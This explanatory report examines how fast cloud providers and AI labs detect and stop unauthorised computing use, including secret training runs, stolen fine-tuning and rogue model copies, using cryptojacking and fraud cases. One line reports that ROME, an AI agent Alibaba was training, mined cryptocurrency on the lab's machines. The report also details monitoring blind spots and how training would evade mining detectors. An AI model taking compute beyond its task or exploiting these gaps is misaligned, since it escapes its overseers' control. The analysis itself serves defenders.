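# How quickly cloud providers and AI labs can notice and stop unauthorised computing use

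## What has to be noticed, and how much time there is

Training and running AI models both take computing hardware, and the owner of that hardware usually keeps records of who used which machines and for how long. If someone trains a model without permission, or a copy of a model runs where it should not, the owner therefore has a chance to notice and stop it. Proposals for limiting harm from powerful AI often count on this as a *containment layer*, one of several safeguards meant to limit the damage after others have failed. How much this layer helps depends a good deal on how quickly the owner notices and responds.

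### The hardware and the work

*Accelerators*, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), are chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. A single computer, or node, may hold eight of them. A cluster is a group of nodes linked so they can share one job, and a data centre is the building that houses the clusters and their power and cooling equipment.

All this arithmetic produces a file of numbers, the model's *weights*. A *training run* is the computation that sets the weights or changes them later. *Fine-tuning* is small-scale training that adjusts finished weights using a modest amount of extra data, for example to teach the model a new skill or to stop it from refusing requests. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy that works as well as the original.

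### Who is in a position to see it

A *cloud provider* rents out computers over the internet to customers, also called tenants. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a provider can observe, based partly on interviews with six providers. A provider knows the name and payment details the customer gives, which a determined customer can fake. It also knows which machines the customer rented and for how many hours, because it charges for them, and the customer can hardly falsify those records. It collects *telemetry*, which means readings such as power draw, network traffic between nodes and, at some companies, how busy each chip is. Providers normally can't see customers' code and data, because they design their systems that way.

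Billing records show how many chips a job ran on and for how many hours. Together these give an upper limit on the computation the job can have used, whatever the customer was doing. Providers can, and often do, cut off a whole account, but Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not single out one model inside an account without looking at the customer's code or data.

The provider doesn't know what a customer meant to run, so a thief using a stolen login looks like a customer in good standing buying more of the usual product. Only the account's real owner can tell straight away that the jobs are not its own, and only if somebody there is watching the usage figures.

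A lab that owns its cluster has the best view of anyone because it sees both the hardware readings and the code, but outsiders have to trust what the lab reports. For this reason, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat the tenant and the hardware operator as separate problems in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. A tenant controls only its own programs, while an operator controls all the software on the machine and could give a regulator invented readings unless something in the chips prevented it.

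### Four events that need different responses

The largest unauthorised use anyone might need to notice is a secret training run for a powerful new model, which would occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. A common yardstick is 10^26 operations, the size above which a US rule, since rescinded, required developers to report a run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and 5.2 × 10^25, about half the yardstick, for Llama 4 Behemoth. Most of the harm from a secret run would come from the finished weights, so stopping it halfway would prevent much of that harm, although half-trained weights may already be of some use.

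Fine-tuning someone else's finished model without permission is a far smaller job. It fits on one node, and from outside it looks like any of thousands of legitimate jobs.

A third kind of event involves no training. An *unauthorised model copy* is a model running without the permission of its owner or of the hardware's owner, possibly on rented or stolen machines. Harm can begin with its first answer and continue for as long as it runs, with no fixed end point. If someone has meanwhile moved the weights to another machine, switching off the first one does little to stop the harm.

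The lab's own agent, an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, may also start using computers in ways its task did not call for. The account and the machine can both be legitimate even though the use is unauthorised, so checking identity or payment would not reveal the problem.

### The timing test

*Time to detection* runs from the start of the unauthorised activity until a responsible person or system recognises it for what it is. *Time to response* runs from that moment until the activity has stopped. An alert that nobody reads is not yet detection, and a decision to close an account is not yet a response while the machines are still working. The containment layer holds if

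time to detection + time to response < time the activity needs to do its harm.

The rule comes from computer security, where the writer Winn Schwartau introduced it in 1999 as "time-based security". In his example, burglars smash the window of a jewellery shop. The glass does not delay them, the alarm detects the break-in within a second, and the burglars allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and its owner can work out how much jewellery a burglar could take in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau allows ten seconds for detection, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to where they can act, and two minutes to fix the problem. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, nearly all of it response time. He chose the five-minute figure to spare his audiences' feelings, and he notes that notification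 alone can take 64 hours, the time from 5 pm on a Friday to 9 am on a Monday.

The layer can fail even when detection is instant. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with a hijacking from February 2014, in which the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control that he had taken the plane and was heading for Geneva. He landed there at 6:02 a.m. without an escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

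Suppose a defender checks the system only at fixed intervals, but often enough to catch each attack before the next one. In their mathematical model, the attacker then holds the system for an average of half the interval between checks, plus the time needed to recognise the attack and react to it. If a cloud customer would learn of misuse only from a monthly bill, the attacker therefore has about two weeks, on average, before anyone looks.

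The time available before harm is done is often harder to estimate. A secret training run has a rough completion date, but a thief running jobs on someone else's account costs the victim money from the first minute. Noticing and stopping the theft faster can therefore reduce the loss but not prevent it entirely.

### A worked example

How long does a run of 10^26 operations take? Assume each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is close to what Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth, 390 trillion per second on each of about 32,000 GPUs. Ten thousand such chips manage 4 × 10^18 operations per second between them, and 10^26 divided by that is 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, and assuming they work together as efficiently, it is about 29 days. (By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI's estimate for Behemoth corresponds to some 48 days on Meta's cluster.)

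At the same speed, a fine-tuning job on eight chips completes about 2.8 × 10^20 operations in a day, roughly three millionths of the big run. Training needs about six operations per weight for every token (a word or a piece of one): two to compute the model's output and four to work out the corrections. A day on eight chips is therefore enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on some 650 million tokens, far more than many fine-tuning jobs use. Eight chips can also handle a model of that size. Rahman and Tajdari ran brief training jobs on models of up to 70 billion weights, using machines with no more than eight data-centre cards.

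| Job | Chips | Time to finish | Done after one day | Done after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 10,000 | about 290 days | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | about 29 days | 3.5% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | a day or less | all of it | all of it |

With a delay of one day, the provider would catch the big run when it has barely begun but miss the fine-tuning job. Even after two weeks, the jobs in the first two rows would still be running. To stop the job in the third row, the provider would have to recognise it and end it within hours, even at weekends.

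These durations are getting shorter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Anyone who can get more or faster chips will finish the same run sooner, but nothing comparable shortens the time it takes to wake someone at night and get them to approve a shutdown.

### False alarms

Shutting down every suspicious job at once could stop mostly innocent work, because nearly everything that happens in a data centre is innocent. A detector can be right about almost every job and still be wrong in almost every alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works this out for a small computer installation that logs a million events a day. It assumes two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten events, so 20 events in a million are hostile. If the detector catches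 all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He also mentions old security lore that the time to get past an alarm system is daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Detectors have not come close to Axelsson's one in 100,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviewed the question two decades later and found that most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flagged about one innocent event in a hundred. Rahman and Tajdari's detector for accelerators has a *false-positive rate* of 3.06%. If a provider hosted 10,000 jobs and one was unauthorised, the detector would wrongly flag about 306 of the others. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high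 if a false positive means reporting a customer to a regulator.

False alarms therefore cause delay, because somebody has to check each alert before shutting anything down, just as the police in Schwartau's example spend 20 seconds deciding whether the call is genuine. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* even proposes deliberate waiting times, because acting on every signal is so costly when intruders are rare. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a tool for spotting malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than expected. It recommends employing analysts to sift through them, since a stricter tool would miss more real attacks. But the defender may not have time for this. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-over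 of the access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If an analyst puts off a minor-looking alert, the second group may already have access by the time anyone investigates.

The problem is much milder for the largest training runs. Few customers rent tens of thousands of accelerators, so a provider can focus on those few and ask them questions if necessary. Small jobs are harder to pick out because there are so many of them, and they also finish within a day.

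### What published detection times measure

One way to fill in the left-hand side of the test is to look up how long detection takes in practice. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days from intrusion to discovery for the break-ins that the Google-owned consultancy investigated in 2025. By the table above, a 100,000-chip run would be almost half finished by then. The comparison is loose, because Mandiant's intruders were mostly hiding in company networks, where they need very little computing power and so leave fewer signs.

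A more basic problem is that the published median covers only intrusions that were discovered. If ten intruders break in, and the victims find five of them after a day and never find the other five, the published median is one day. Long intrusions that are still going on are also missing, and will appear in a later year's figures, if at all. Mandiant's median also changes with the mix of cases. It rose from 11 days to 14 largely because more of the investigations involved espionage and North Korean IT workers, two groups with a median of 122 days each, so we can learn little from the rise about whether defenders became slower.

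In 14% of Mandiant's cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The detection time in these cases is how long the attackers took to send their demand, so it doesn't reflect anyone's vigilance.

The starting date is often uncertain too, because investigators have to reconstruct it afterwards. Mandiant describes a group of intrusions that lasted 393 days on average, at organisations where the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. The record of how the attacker got in was gone long before anyone looked for it. Researchers who work from official breach notices have similar trouble. Of the 2,123 notices to California's attorney general in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022), 11.35% lacked a necessary date. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) takes the earliest possible date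 as the start, which suits insurers but tends to lengthen the measured delay. It also could not separate discovery from notification, because only Maine had three years of discovery dates.

Farhang and Grossklags found nearly all of these problems in one public database. Of 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, though about 72% of these incidents took less than that and a third took 60 days or less. One incident was dated October 2014 with a discovery time of six years, but the database ended in 2016, so the date was probably that of the discovery. Containment time was supposed to run from the break-in to the repair, yet many entries gave a containment time shorter than the discovery time, apparently because the people filling in the form had counted only the repair.

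Records of AI failures are newer and have a further gap. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) compares 36 verifiable public incidents and finds that infrastructure faults, which set off ordinary error alerts, were noticed within minutes or hours, while the slowest class of failure took months to notice. The collection includes only incidents with documented harm, so it omits failures caught before they hurt anyone as well as those nobody has caught yet.

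## Cryptocurrency mining in hijacked cloud accounts

*Cryptojacking* (mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission) is a closer comparison for unauthorised AI work than the break-ins in Mandiant's figures, because the intruder's aim is to steal computing power. It is also common enough that the large cloud providers have published a lot about it.

A mining computer guesses numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and whoever finds such a number first earns new coins. The guessing takes so much hardware that, as Microsoft explained in 2023, nobody can profit from mining on cloud machines they pay for themselves. Some miners therefore open accounts by fraud or use up free trials. ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba was training, mined on the lab's own machines. Other miners steal a customer's login and rent machines in that customer's name, leaving the customer with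 the bill.

### The campaign against AWS customers

On 2 November 2025, attackers began using stolen logins to mine cryptocurrency in the accounts of Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers. The main report on the campaign is AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, which is partly an advertisement for GuardDuty, the company's threat-detection service.

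The attackers had valid logins with close to full administrator powers, so they did not need a flaw in AWS's systems. They worked from an outside hosting company, checking how many machines each account could rent and sending test requests to see whether the login had permission to start them. Their scripts then rented the machines and launched the miners, which were running within ten minutes of the attackers' first access.

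In some attacks, the scripts created more than 50 clusters on AWS's container service, which runs packaged programs on computers that the customer does not have to manage. They also set up 14 groups of virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that each behave like a separate one). Each group was set to start with 20 machines and grow to at most 999, for a total of 280 at the start and nearly 14,000 at the limit. The account's quota, the most that a provider lets one customer rent, would normally stop the growth much earlier. The scripts configured some of the groups to use machines with GPUs or other AI chips, including types that customers rent to train models.

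AWS does not report how many victims there were. It says the packaged mining program was downloaded more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of software, before it disappeared. But each copy that starts may be a new download, so one victim running ten copies on each of 50 clusters could account for 500 downloads.

GuardDuty could detect logins from unfamiliar networks and places, followed by requests that were unusual for those accounts. It could also detect the new machines contacting addresses on its list of mining sites and, if a customer had switched on an optional monitor inside the machines, the mining program starting. GuardDuty's Extended Threat Detection feature combined such signals into a single alert, rated critical, that an intruder controlled a whole group of machines. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2* (2025) announced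 the feature for virtual machines on 5 December, a month after the campaign began, so the first victims presumably had to rely on the older, separate alerts.

AWS says only that GuardDuty alerted customers "quickly". The one interval it gives, ten minutes, measures how fast the attackers worked. AWS does not give the time from first access to first alert, the time until somebody read the alert, or the time until the last miner stopped. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AWS first detected the activity on 2 November, but AWS's own text gives that date as the start of the campaign. AWS's engineers recognised the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, so the attackers must have reached several customers by then. AWS still described the campaign as ongoing when it published its report in December.

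The attackers had turned on termination protection, a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, so victims had to turn it off before they could delete the miners. This need not take an engineer long, but an automatic clean-up program that does not expect the setting may fail, and somebody then has to notice the failure. The attackers also left behind a publicly reachable program and a new user account with permission to send email, apparently for phishing, so deleting every miner would not have removed the intruder. The clean-up fell to the customers because AWS treats what happens inside an account as mainly their responsibility.

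### From break-in to shutdown

Miners were also quick to start four years earlier. Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021) covered 50 machines on Google's cloud that attackers had recently taken over. Of these, 86% were mining, and 10% were scanning the internet for further victims. In 58% of the mining cases for which Google could reconstruct a timeline, the machine had downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of the break-in. Google does not say how many cases had a timeline, but there can be at most 43. Google concluded that a person could hardly ever intervene in time, and that the best defence was to have no vulnerable machines or to respond automatically.

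The 22 seconds and the ten minutes both cover only what the attackers did, and they have different starting points. In 2021 the attackers took over machines that were already running, in about half of the cases because the password was weak or missing, and then only had to load a program. In 2025 the attackers had the login to a whole account and first had to find out what they could rent with it.

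Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), the best recent source on how quickly defenders notice an incident, estimates that an organisation with strong monitoring does so in "near real-time". Without strong monitoring, discovery takes days to months and may depend on the project's owner happening to notice something. The report does not describe a set of cases behind these estimates. Throughout 2025, Google's engineers saw attackers install mining software on machines that were less than an hour old.

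Google gives a time for one case of its own, in which attackers got into a test machine at a company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, and started mining. Google's standard abuse detection raised an alert, and the security team investigated and contained the break-in within 60 minutes, a job that used to take days. The team had never investigated the application before, but conditions were otherwise favourable. The responders already had permission to enter the machine and copy its disk, and they could cut off a test machine without harming any customer. The 60 minutes is mostly response time, and Google does not say how long the miner had been running when the alert came.

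The same team would have had to wait for a person's approval if the machine had been serving real customers. Google recommends requiring approval in such cases because a shutdown can do as much damage as the attack. A shutdown also wipes the machine's memory, which may hold evidence, and a system set up to keep a fixed number of machines running may automatically undo the containment. An investigator without advance permission may have to ask the provider for access, and Google notes that such support requests can take days.

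Microsoft's newer material also gives some durations, but they are hard to interpret. *Cloud shadows* (Pranavahebbar, 2025) describes intruders who hijacked accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used rented machines to guess passwords and send spam. One set of machines was gone within three hours, while another stayed up for a full day. These times may reflect how quickly the defenders worked, but the intruders also routinely deleted their own machines after three hours to two days. The campaign set off more than 800,000 security alerts. Staff often dismissed the alerts they saw, taking them for false alarms because the traffic came from Microsoft's own addresses.

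Outsiders often notice an intrusion first. Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. In the rest, someone else told them. When the intruders are mining cryptocurrency, the cloud provider may be the one to notice. SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal* reports that Microsoft discovered miners in an Azure account of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and that the charges came to nearly $500,000. None of these publications from Google, Microsoft and Mandiant gives a median time to detection for mining alone.

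### How defenders recognise mining

Some signs appear before any mining starts, when a defender can still prevent the theft. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* lists several, including a login key leaked on a public code-sharing site, a change made through an anonymising network, and sudden activity from a long-dormant account. In the cases Microsoft investigated, the attackers' logins had already triggered high risk scores, and almost none of the hijacked accounts required a second proof of identity beyond the password.

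Attackers then buy computing capacity. Microsoft describes one who ordered GPU machines in one region after another over three hours. The attacker used the login of someone who had never rented a machine before, at an organisation that had never rented a GPU and did not normally use those regions. Miners' orders tend to form a pattern because miners automate them and must order quickly to make money before somebody stops them. An attacker who wants more than the account's quota must also request an increase. Providers review these requests, and in some cases attackers made them up to a month before the machines appeared.

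Once a miner is running, its network traffic is likely to reveal it. A single machine might wait a long time for a winning number, so miners join *pools*, which combine the guesses of many machines and share the earnings. To get paid, the machine has to keep communicating with the pool, and the addresses of the big pools are public. Microsoft lists ten of them and treats a connection to any pool as a strong sign of a break-in. Google Cloud's *Malware* page describes the same method, in which the service compares records of network traffic and address look-ups with a list of known bad addresses.

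Google can also look for the mining program itself. According to Google Cloud, its scanner is part of the software that runs the virtual machines and reads a machine's memory from outside, so an intruder inside the machine has little chance of tampering with the scanner. It looks for fingerprints of known mining programs and for fixed numbers that the mining calculation requires. This is an exception to the rule that providers do not look at customers' code. Customers of Google's premium security service get the scanner by default and can switch it off.

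The scanner checks each machine just after it is created and then every 30 minutes. As in Farhang and Grossklags's model, the average wait is half the interval, so a miner that starts at a random time between two scans runs for an average of 15 minutes before the next one. That is very fast if the scanner recognises the program. But the scanner cannot read machines with encrypted memory or Arm processors, and it recognises few of the miners that run on Windows.

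The last sign is the bill, which takes no special software to check but arrives late. Smith and Peacock (2023), in *New Cryptomining Protection Program offers $1 million for costly cryptomining attacks*, put the cost of a single attack at hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. Customers who haven't set an alert for a sudden rise in costs may learn of the theft only from the monthly statement.

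Somebody has to read the alerts that these signs produce. Miners often start at night, at weekends or on holidays, when they expect less vigilance, so Google Cloud tells customers to monitor their security inbox around the clock. Without that monitoring, an alert could still realistically go unread for the 64 hours of Schwartau's weekend.

### What Google will pay for

Since June 2023, Google has offered to compensate customers if its premium security service misses a mining attack. They can claim the cost of the stolen computing, up to $1 million in any 12 months. If the warning comes late, they can claim the cost of what the miners used before it arrived. A provider would be unlikely to offer this if it expected to miss many attacks, so the offer is some evidence that the detection works.

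Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* limits coverage to ordinary virtual machines running Linux, because the memory scanner supports only those. It excludes Windows machines, machines with encrypted memory and Google's container services. Much of the November 2025 campaign ran on AWS's container service, and a similar attack on Google's equivalents would not be covered.

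A warning ends Google's liability even if nobody reads it, because the customer is responsible for stopping the attack. A warning about an early sign, such as a leaked key, also counts. Google could therefore owe nothing for a miner that its scanner never detected, as long as it had already reported the leaked key. The customer must also claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so attacks that stay hidden for longer don't qualify. Someone who relies on monthly bills to spot an attack could easily miss that deadline.

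Google pays in credits for its own services. The credits expire after 12 months at the latest and probably cost Google less than their face value. The terms give no detection rate or promised detection time. One can conclude from them that Google trusts its scanner to find known kinds of miner on the machines it can read, but nothing in them supports the same confidence about a program that is not in any scanner's records.

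### Is mining a fair stand-in for training?

Hijacking an account to mine cryptocurrency looks much the same as hijacking one to train a model until the machines start. Someone who steals a login for training also has to log in, find out what the account can rent, and order accelerators. The November 2025 attackers requested some of the same machines a trainer would want. The evidence from mining therefore applies fairly well to the early signs of unauthorised training, which are an unusual login and a sudden order.

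Methods that detect cryptocurrency mining by its network traffic or software would work poorly against unauthorised AI training. A training job has no reason to contact a mining pool. It may need to fetch data or send out finished weights, but so do ordinary customers' jobs, often to and from the same popular sites. A thief can also train with the same free software libraries that paying customers use, so a scanner that looked for those libraries in memory would flag practically every AI company on the cloud.

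Pranavahebbar warns that attackers can disguise mining as normal AI training on Azure's machine-learning service, a disguise that an actual training job would not need. Google Cloud advises customers to plan how they will tell mining from legitimate heavy computing, for example by labelling the projects that are supposed to do such computing. These labels let the customer spot a training job in the wrong project, but they don't help if the thief uses a project where training is normal.

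How quickly the theft is noticed depends a good deal on whose account it is. At a firm that has never rented a GPU, eight of them would stand out on the first day. The thief might not be able to get them at all. According to Pranavahebbar, the quota for GPU machines on Azure's machine-learning service starts at zero, so a thief there would have to request an increase and wait for an answer. An AI company's account already has the quota, and eight more GPUs would attract little attention.

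There is a good reply to this argument where large training runs are concerned, which is that nobody can hide the scale and the cost. Assume that renting one accelerator costs $2 an hour, a round figure for illustration. At the speed used in the earlier example, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Here is how that compares with the mining losses and with a day's fine-tuning on eight chips:

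| Use | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on eight chips for a day | 192 | $384 | 0.0003% |
| Mining loss reported by Microsoft | 150,000 | $300,000 | 0.2% |
| USAID's mining loss | 250,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | 100% |

If the defenders in the USAID case had faced a huge training run and noticed it after the same amount of spending, the run would have been less than half a percent complete. They would have had fewer signs to detect it by, without the mining-pool traffic and known code, but even if they had noticed it only after a hundred times as much spending, they could still have stopped it before halfway.

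A hijacked account is also poorly suited to a large training run, which normally needs all its accelerators to stay connected by fast links. Few customers have a quota large enough for one. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can use whatever is available in any region and loses little when one machine disappears. Many of the machines in the AWS campaign were cheap ones that the provider can take back at any time.

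The reply does not apply to small jobs. At $384 a day, a thief could fine-tune on eight chips for about 780 days with the computing that miners stole in Microsoft's $300,000 cases. Miners give off every sign that a fine-tuning thief does and several more, yet some still ran up bills of that size, so the mining record is a best case for detecting these small jobs. A stolen fine-tuning job in an AI company's account would probably be too small to trigger a cost alert, and the unfamiliar login might be the only warning.

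## Customers who obtained cloud computing by fraud

The owner of a hijacked cloud account can notice unfamiliar jobs or the bill, but a new account opened by a fraudster usually has no such owner, so only the provider can notice the fraud. To the provider, the fraudster looks like a new customer whose business is growing quickly. Somebody who rented machines to run an unauthorised copy of a model would look much the same.

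### The prosecution of Charles O. Parks III

From about January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, mined cryptocurrency on rented cloud machines and left the bills unpaid. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, announced the charges in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). The office valued the computing at more than $3.5 million and the coins at nearly $1 million. Prosecutors did not name the two providers. According to DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*, the indictment describes a Seattle company that lost $2.5 million and a company in Redmond, Washington, that lost more than $969,000. DCD took them to be Amazon and Microsoft and asked both to confirm this.

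Parks registered his accounts under various names, company affiliations and email addresses. Some of the addresses belonged to companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, so a provider that looked up the companies might have found nothing wrong. He persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service and to defer his bills. The deferral was especially useful to him because it delayed the clearest sign that a customer never intended to pay, an unpaid bill. In a passage of the indictment quoted by Toulas (2024), Parks repeatedly asks one provider for expensive GPU machines and launches tens of thousands of them.

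$3.5 million over eight months averages about $14,400 a day. At the round figure of $2 an hour per accelerator used earlier, that would pay for 300 accelerators running continuously.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, as the office reported in *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Case*. In August 2025, Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to one year and one day in prison. Parks also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and the court left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

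### From the first warning sign to the cut-off

The providers noticed Parks's questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances and asked him about them, but prosecutors say he deflected the questions. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that he didn't respond at all. The prosecutors' version fits better with their statement on his sentence, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, which reports that Parks told one provider he was building "a global online training company" and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. Neither the company nor the students existed. It isn't clear whether he told this story to get more machines or to explain the ones he already had.

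A provider could have checked his story without looking at his data, by comparing ordinary telemetry with what he had said about his business. An online school sends video and course material to its students and has little use for tens of thousands of GPU machines, whereas a miner keeps its chips busy around the clock and sends out very little.

Asking a customer questions does not count as detection here, because nobody has yet recognised the activity as fraud. At least one provider did recognise it. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports from the indictment that Parks set up five accounts at one company. Twice he was using a new account within a day of the company suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The company had therefore detected the fraud and stopped it on the suspended accounts, but this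 did not prevent Parks from mining on its machines again.

Neither the prosecutors' announcements nor Reddick's report gives dates for the questions or the suspensions, so the only firm limit on the time from the first warning sign to the cut-off is the length of the whole scheme, about eight months. If the five accounts ran one after another, they lasted at most seven weeks each on average, but some could have lasted much longer if they overlapped. At Parks's average rate, each week of delay cost the providers about $100,000.

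In a September 2022 video, Parks boasted that he had spent the first ten days of 2021 writing a "crypto script", had not worked for the rest of the year, and had bought a Mercedes by April. He was promoting himself as a guide to getting rich, so he had reason to exaggerate. But if the dates are right, he made enough from stolen computing to buy a luxury car within about three months, and the scheme continued for another four months.

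The mining stopped in August 2021, also for unclear reasons. He was not arrested until 13 April 2024, more than two and a half years later, so the arrest did not stop it. A prosecution this slow may deter other fraudsters, but it cannot stop unauthorised use while it is happening.

A similar case suggests that even a very large customer can escape notice for a while. *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington) describes the charges against Ho Jun Jia, who allegedly mined cryptocurrency on accounts at AWS, Google and other providers from October 2017 to February 2018. Prosecutors said in 2019 that he had left more than $5 million unpaid, about $33,000 for each day of the scheme. He was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by volume of data used, though not necessarily by spending. Like Parks, he allegedly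 persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and defer his bills.

Ho allegedly opened accounts with the stolen identity and credit card details of a well-known video-game developer in California, so in his case an outsider could have reported the fraud. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected it. A company that regularly pays for cloud computing may not question an extra invoice.

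### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 small accounts

Another group did the opposite, using a very large number of accounts that were each worth almost nothing. Many online services let new users run small programs for free, and using such offers to mine cryptocurrency is called *freejacking*. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a freejacking operation that Morin's employer, the cloud-security company Sysdig, named PurpleUrchin. The operation ran on GitHub, where programmers store and test code, on Heroku, which runs customers' applications, and on several smaller services.

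Sysdig found the operation when its automated analysis flagged suspicious behaviour in a packaged program on Docker Hub, not by examining accounts. The researchers looked into the program partly because it and its owner had odd names. They found more than 130 related packages, which led them to over 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on a service called Buddy. Most of the packages had not changed since the group opened its Docker Hub account in April 2022, so the evidence had been public for about six months.

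Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's programs and access logs. In *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, Unit 42 counts more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. Sysdig had therefore found only about 2% of the Heroku accounts. Unit 42 warns that its own view was also limited, at least for GitHub.

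Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra and places it in South Africa. It traced the group's activity back to August 2019, but also says, with medium confidence, that operations likely began in early 2020. Both dates are more than two and a half years before Sysdig reported the operation in October 2022. The group continued after the report, and in November it was opening three to five new GitHub accounts every minute, the fastest rate Unit 42 saw.

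The providers may have caught many of the accounts while the operation was still running. Morin saw the group create repositories on GitHub and use them for only a day or two, after which some disappeared. She could not tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them on reaching the free limit. Losing accounts hardly mattered to the group, because it had automated opening new ones.

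This method earned very little for the computing it used. Morin estimates that a free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that the group would have had to use about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing to earn $137. Parks's coins were worth roughly 28 cents for each dollar of computing he took, over 200 times the group's return. Some of the small accounts also left unpaid bills. One of the largest that Unit 42 found was $190, though it suspects there were larger ones.

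### One large account or many small ones

Parks's five accounts at one provider used an average of about $500,000 worth of computing each if that provider was the Seattle company, or $194,000 if it was the one in Redmond. Usage that large was bound to draw scrutiny, and it did. But the providers had difficulty deciding whether to believe the customer. Cloud providers want new customers to grow, and cutting off an honest one could lose them a valuable account. Parks only had to convince them often enough to keep mining until the next suspension.

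An account that costs $15 a month does not justify a phone call, and an investigator who looked at one would find a trivial breach of the free-trial rules. The accounts could be linked because they ran packages from the same Docker Hub account and their mining programs reported to servers that the group controlled. Each provider saw only its own share of the accounts. Once the researchers had the packages, they could trace thousands of accounts, including some on services that had no business connection with each other.

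The discovery was also partly luck, because the group had stored its tools in a public library that a security company was scanning. Both Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks sell products that look for this kind of activity, so they had a commercial reason to search and publish. A group that kept its tools private would have been harder for outsiders to find, though a provider could still have compared the accounts on its own service.

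The provider also failed to link Parks's accounts. At least twice, it suspended one for fraud but did not stop him from using another a day later. Toulas suggests stricter identity checks, lower limits for new accounts and better detection of unusual use. Identity checks, which some governments have tried to make compulsory, would help most with linking accounts, because a suspended customer would need a new identity as well as a new email address. Parks was good at getting exceptions, so lower limits would have slowed him down only if staff had refused to make them.

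### What the two patterns could supply

The same amounts of computing would achieve much more in some kinds of AI work than in others. The estimates below use the earlier figures of $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second. For the free accounts, they use the limits Morin gives, which are two ordinary processor cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and, on GitHub, about 33 hours a month. They also assume a generous 5 × 10^10 useful operations per second for each core.

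| Source of computing | Accelerator-hours | Operations, if used for training | Share of a 10^26 run | Model copies, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, eight months | 1.75 million | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% | about 37 throughout |
| 130,000 free accounts, one month | none | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.0015% | none |
| One account with $190 unpaid | 95 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.00014% | one, for 12 hours |

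Free accounts are close to useless for training. Eight accelerators, which anyone could rent legitimately, would do in less than six days what all 130,000 accounts together would do in a month, and renting them for that long would cost about $2,200. Even this comparison assumes that the accounts could work as one machine. In ordinary training, the chips must combine their corrections to the weights after every step, and thousands of free accounts on different services could do this only over the public internet.

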